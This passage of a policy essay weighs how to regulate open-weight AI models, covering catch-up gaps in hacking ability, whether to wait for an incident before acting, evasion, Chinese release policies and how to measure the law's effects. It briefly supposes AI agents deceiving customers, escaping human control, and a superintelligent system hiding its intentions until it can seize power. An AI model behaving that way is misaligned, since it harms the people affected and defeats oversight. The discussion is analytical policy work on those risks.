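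Misaligned agents are harder to classify. An agent that deletes files or deceives customers does more damage as more businesses use it, but a sufficiently capable one that escaped human control might need only one opportunity to cause harm. It would be prudent to regulate the most capable models as if a single copy could cause the harm, and the rest according to how widely people use them.

### How much time a rule on hosted models buys

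Dangerous abilities have usually appeared first in hosted models, where a regulator can require safeguards. Until an open-weight model catches up, few people can use those abilities without the safeguards. A rule on hosted models is therefore worth having even if it doesn't affect open-weight models, but its value depends on how long they take to catch up.

In the latest measurement, Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind publicly available closed models. He counted from the date when one of them first reached Kimi's score on a general index of ability. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By this measure, the delay would roughly double if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights.

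The gap in hacking ability seems to be longer. The British estimate of four to seven months comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It gave open and closed models 70 hacking tasks and compared the release dates of models with similar scores. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

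Some of the variation comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the gap on private questions is probably more trustworthy. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score internally before they release a model, which would give them more warning than the release dates suggest. A cautious drafter would plan on only three months.

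Defenders can use those months to repair software, but the repairs can help attackers. Firefox's developers publish changes to the browser's code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such changes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Z.AI's staged release had delayed the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.AI meant to remove the ability in that time, two weeks was evidently not enough. Software companies would get more from the delay if they shortened the time between publishing a repair and installing it on users' machines.

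The delay is less useful against misalignment. Fixing a flaw in Firefox protects against every model that could find it. But a fault that inspectors find in a hosted model may not exist in the open-weight model that matches its abilities four months later, and the newer model may have faults of its own. Inspectors can use that time to prepare better tests and a list of the jobs that nobody should give to an untested agent.

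### Whether to wait for an incident

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that AI safety campaigners should not push for a ban on open weights now. He thinks open weights probably can't last, and he is willing to wait for events to show this. He also thinks voters resent making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but demand action as soon as a small one happens. He concludes that campaigners should fight for early action only if "waiting until the first foreshock would be too late".

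By that test, Alexander would wait on hacking. After criminals used open-weight models to do billions of dollars of damage, the government would step in, long before the internet collapsed. He would also wait, more reluctantly, on bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the incidents he looked at is zero. AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should alarm governments before a large one is possible.

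Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack before AI makes attacks far more effective. Suppose that AI already doubles the effectiveness of an attack, and that this multiplier doubles every two months. It would pass a thousand in about 18 months. If attempts happen at random and average one every two years, there is a 47 percent chance that nobody makes one in that time. Alexander replies that AI will also make attempts more frequent. If it quadrupled their frequency, the chance of getting no warning would fall to 5 percent. His case therefore depends heavily on how much AI increases the frequency of attempts, which nobody knows, and on investigators noticing that the attacker used AI.

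Progress may also come in jumps. AISI says two closed models released in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. If ability in biology jumped by a similar amount, the first open-weight model to alarm anyone might already be very dangerous.

The argument for acting before release is that nobody can recall published weights. A ban passed the day after an attack would stop the next model but leave the attacker's model, and everything published before it, in circulation. Waiting for an attack would therefore be a serious mistake unless those models are only slightly dangerous.

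Waiting may also take longer than Alexander expects. He cites the July attack on Hugging Face as an example of a shock that changes politics. Nearly five months later, California has sued OpenAI, but Congress still doesn't require developers to test their models for alignment.

The two sides are closer on alignment than they look. Alexander thinks the danger of a superintelligent AI seizing control does pass his test, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready, and alignment research might need years. He worries less about open-weight models seizing control because he expects closed models to reach that level of capability first. His reasoning therefore supports passing a law early for the leading developers' most capable models and waiting to regulate nearly all open-weight models.

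A legislature could also pass a law now that takes effect later. It could write the licensing rules, set up the testing body and name the event that brings the rules into force. That event could be a test result, such as a finding that an unreleased model gives untrained people substantial help in making a pathogen. This would be a better trigger than the more obvious one, a death that investigators attribute to an AI-assisted attack, because the rules would start before anyone published the model. Supporters of open weights might fight such a law as hard as an immediate ban, in which case it would save little of the political effort Alexander wants to save.

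### Evasion and hidden use

Even a law that anyone could physically evade would change what most firms and researchers do. Researchers want to publish their results and tell their friends what they work on. Companies need customers, insurers and recruits, few of whom want to be associated with an illegal product. A bank will not run a forbidden model just because it could get away with it. This pressure works for the first two rows of the table and part of the third.

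It works only if people think the law is reasonable, and many truck owners plainly didn't think so about pollution controls.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that a restriction also drives some users to places where hardly anyone can audit them. People can already run compressed models on ordinary computers with free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio.

A ban does make the remaining unaligned use harder to see, but that does not mean there is more of it. Suppose that before a law, 30 of every 100 units of use are unaligned and officials can observe 20 of those 30. After the law, 6 are unaligned and officials can observe 1. The hidden share of unaligned use has risen from a third to five-sixths, but the hidden amount has fallen from 10 units to 5. A critic who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that the law had backfired.

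Still, officials lose some valuable information, because researchers who work in secret don't report the faults they find. A law could limit this loss by letting people report faults in a forbidden model without penalty.

### Countries outside the law

A national law cannot stop a developer in another country from publishing weights, and for now most of the important developers are Chinese. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could certainly stop them but has so far judged the risk of each release acceptable. Open releases have considerable benefits: they attract investors and talent to Chinese start-ups, win goodwill and potential cloud customers abroad, and let companies with few chips reach users they couldn't serve themselves.

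Xi Jinping endorsed openness in a speech in July, but Webster stresses that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might make Beijing change its policy, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, since the state already watches the domestic internet closely.

In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would cover models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or other online services. The American order against Fable, by contrast, treated access to a hosted model as an export. Technology that is already public would be exempt from the Chinese controls, and open-source exports would get simplified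 licensing. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing could shut off the supply of open AI, not that it is doing so.

The simplified licence may be the part most relevant to an alignment law. The reports do not make clear whether it applies to new open-weight releases. If it does, Chinese officials would have a procedure for approving them and could later add a safety test to it.

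Some Chinese developers have already set conditions of their own. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy under which a model approved for its website needs a separate approval before the company releases the weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company will place each model in one of three tiers for each risk, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control:

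1. If the model is less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model, DeepSeek can release the weights.
2. If it equals or exceeds that model, DeepSeek must first do further analysis, reduce the risk and approve the release specifically.
3. If it reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek can't release the weights without documented evidence that the model stays safely below the company's red lines.

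DeepSeek will also test models intended for open release without the filters it uses on its own service, since many users would run them that way. This policy is sensible, and stricter than a drafter might have expected from a company known for giving its models away. Its weakness is the first tier, where the standard loosens for everyone else whenever any developer publishes a more capable model. A few careless releases by competitors could therefore let DeepSeek publish almost anything. DeepSeek also judges its own models, and nobody would penalise it for judging them too generously.

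Governments can check some of this themselves, because anyone can test a model whose weights are public. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. British and American officials have also assessed Chinese models together. Testing a model after its weights are published can't prevent its release, but regulators can use the results to decide which files hubs and cloud companies should refuse.

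Testing before publication needs the developer's agreement, and probably Beijing's. In September, the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. They could begin by running the same alignment tests on models that are already public and comparing the results, since neither side would have to reveal a secret model. Agreement would be harder on tests for hacking and biology, because an adversary can learn from them.

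A more ambitious plan would certify countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would check whether each country enforces agreed minimum standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national oversight of airlines. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A country would have to enforce these bans to keep its certificate, so it could not easily leave enforcement to others.

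The threat of losing export markets might well persuade a government beyond the reach of foreign law to join. But customs officers can't tell from a shipment of furniture whether the factory used an uncertified model to plan its deliveries, and a free download doesn't pass through customs. Many poorer countries would also need a reason to join. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered accelerators. Countries without them often rely on small open-weight models, so they will want certified models they can afford to run. The plan could work only if the United States and China both joined, and each would have to let outsiders judge its regulators.

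### Monitoring the law

Officials should start measuring before the legislature announces a starting date, because people will download models they expect to lose. They need four figures:

1. The amount of use in each row of the leakage table. Hosting companies can report their traffic and hubs their downloads, and surveys can estimate how much people run privately.
2. The rate of misbehaviour in each row, from the same tests that the law will use.
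3. The gap between the best hosted and open-weight models, measured by the same method every time, since different methods give answers from three months to ten.
4. The supply of altered models. 10a Labs' monthly count on Hugging Face would serve as a first baseline.

Leakage shows up as people covered by the law still using unaligned models. Displacement shows up as traffic moving to foreign hosts, downloads rising on hubs the law doesn't reach, or employees using forbidden tools. Gartner's survey of such tools would be much more informative if someone repeated it before and after a rule took effect.

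Any of these figures might change for reasons other than the rule, so officials also need a comparison. Suppose privately run models account for 15 percent of AI use when the rule starts and 20 percent a year later. If the share in a similar country without the rule rose from 15 to 18 percent, the rule probably caused about two percentage points of the five-point increase. If no country is similar enough, the legislature could start the rule in some industries a year before others and compare the two groups.

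Audits should sample businesses at random. Inspectors who visit only firms they suspect will find many offenders but won't learn how common they are. An inspector who tests 200 businesses at random and finds 30 breaking the rule knows only that the true share is probably between 10 and 20 percent. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 15 to 10 percent, the inspector needs to test about 700 businesses in each round. Inspectors can audit a hosted model through an ordinary customer account, but they need to test open-weight models both with the filters their operators use and, as in DeepSeek's policy, without them.

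Nobody can draw a random sample of malicious users, but officials can follow indirect signs, such as police reports, the price criminals charge for access to altered models, and the number of programs built on those models. They should also accept that a year without an incident proves little. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, five years will pass without it 59 percent of the time.

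The first full review should come after about a year. The main figures should be published every three months, because an open-weight model can catch up with the frontier between annual reviews. Legislatures often make such laws expire unless they vote to renew them. This is sensible for rules on hosted models, since officials can reimpose the rules if things go wrong. But letting a licensing requirement for publishing weights expire is dangerous, because a developer could wait for it to lapse and release a model the next day. That requirement should stay in force until the legislature votes to end it.

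The law should also state in advance what would count as failure. Otherwise, supporters can cite any bad result as a reason for stricter enforcement, and opponents can cite any leak as proof that the law never worked.

| Part of the law | What to measure | Reason to narrow or repeal it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for hosted models | Misbehaviour in ordinary customer accounts | Models that pass behave no better in use than earlier models did |
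| Retesting by businesses | Failures in random audits, and what the tests cost | Failures have not fallen after two reviews |
| Duties on hubs and cloud companies | Use of failed models through every channel, including foreign ones | Total use has fallen no more than in the comparison group |
| Licence to publish weights | Time until someone else publishes an equally capable model | Equally capable weights usually appear within weeks of a refusal |

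When the reviewers apply the last condition, they should compare how the two models behave as well as what they can do. Refusing the licence still did some good if the other developer's model is just as capable but better aligned. Somebody other than the regulator should conduct the review, because an agency is unlikely to recommend ending its own role.
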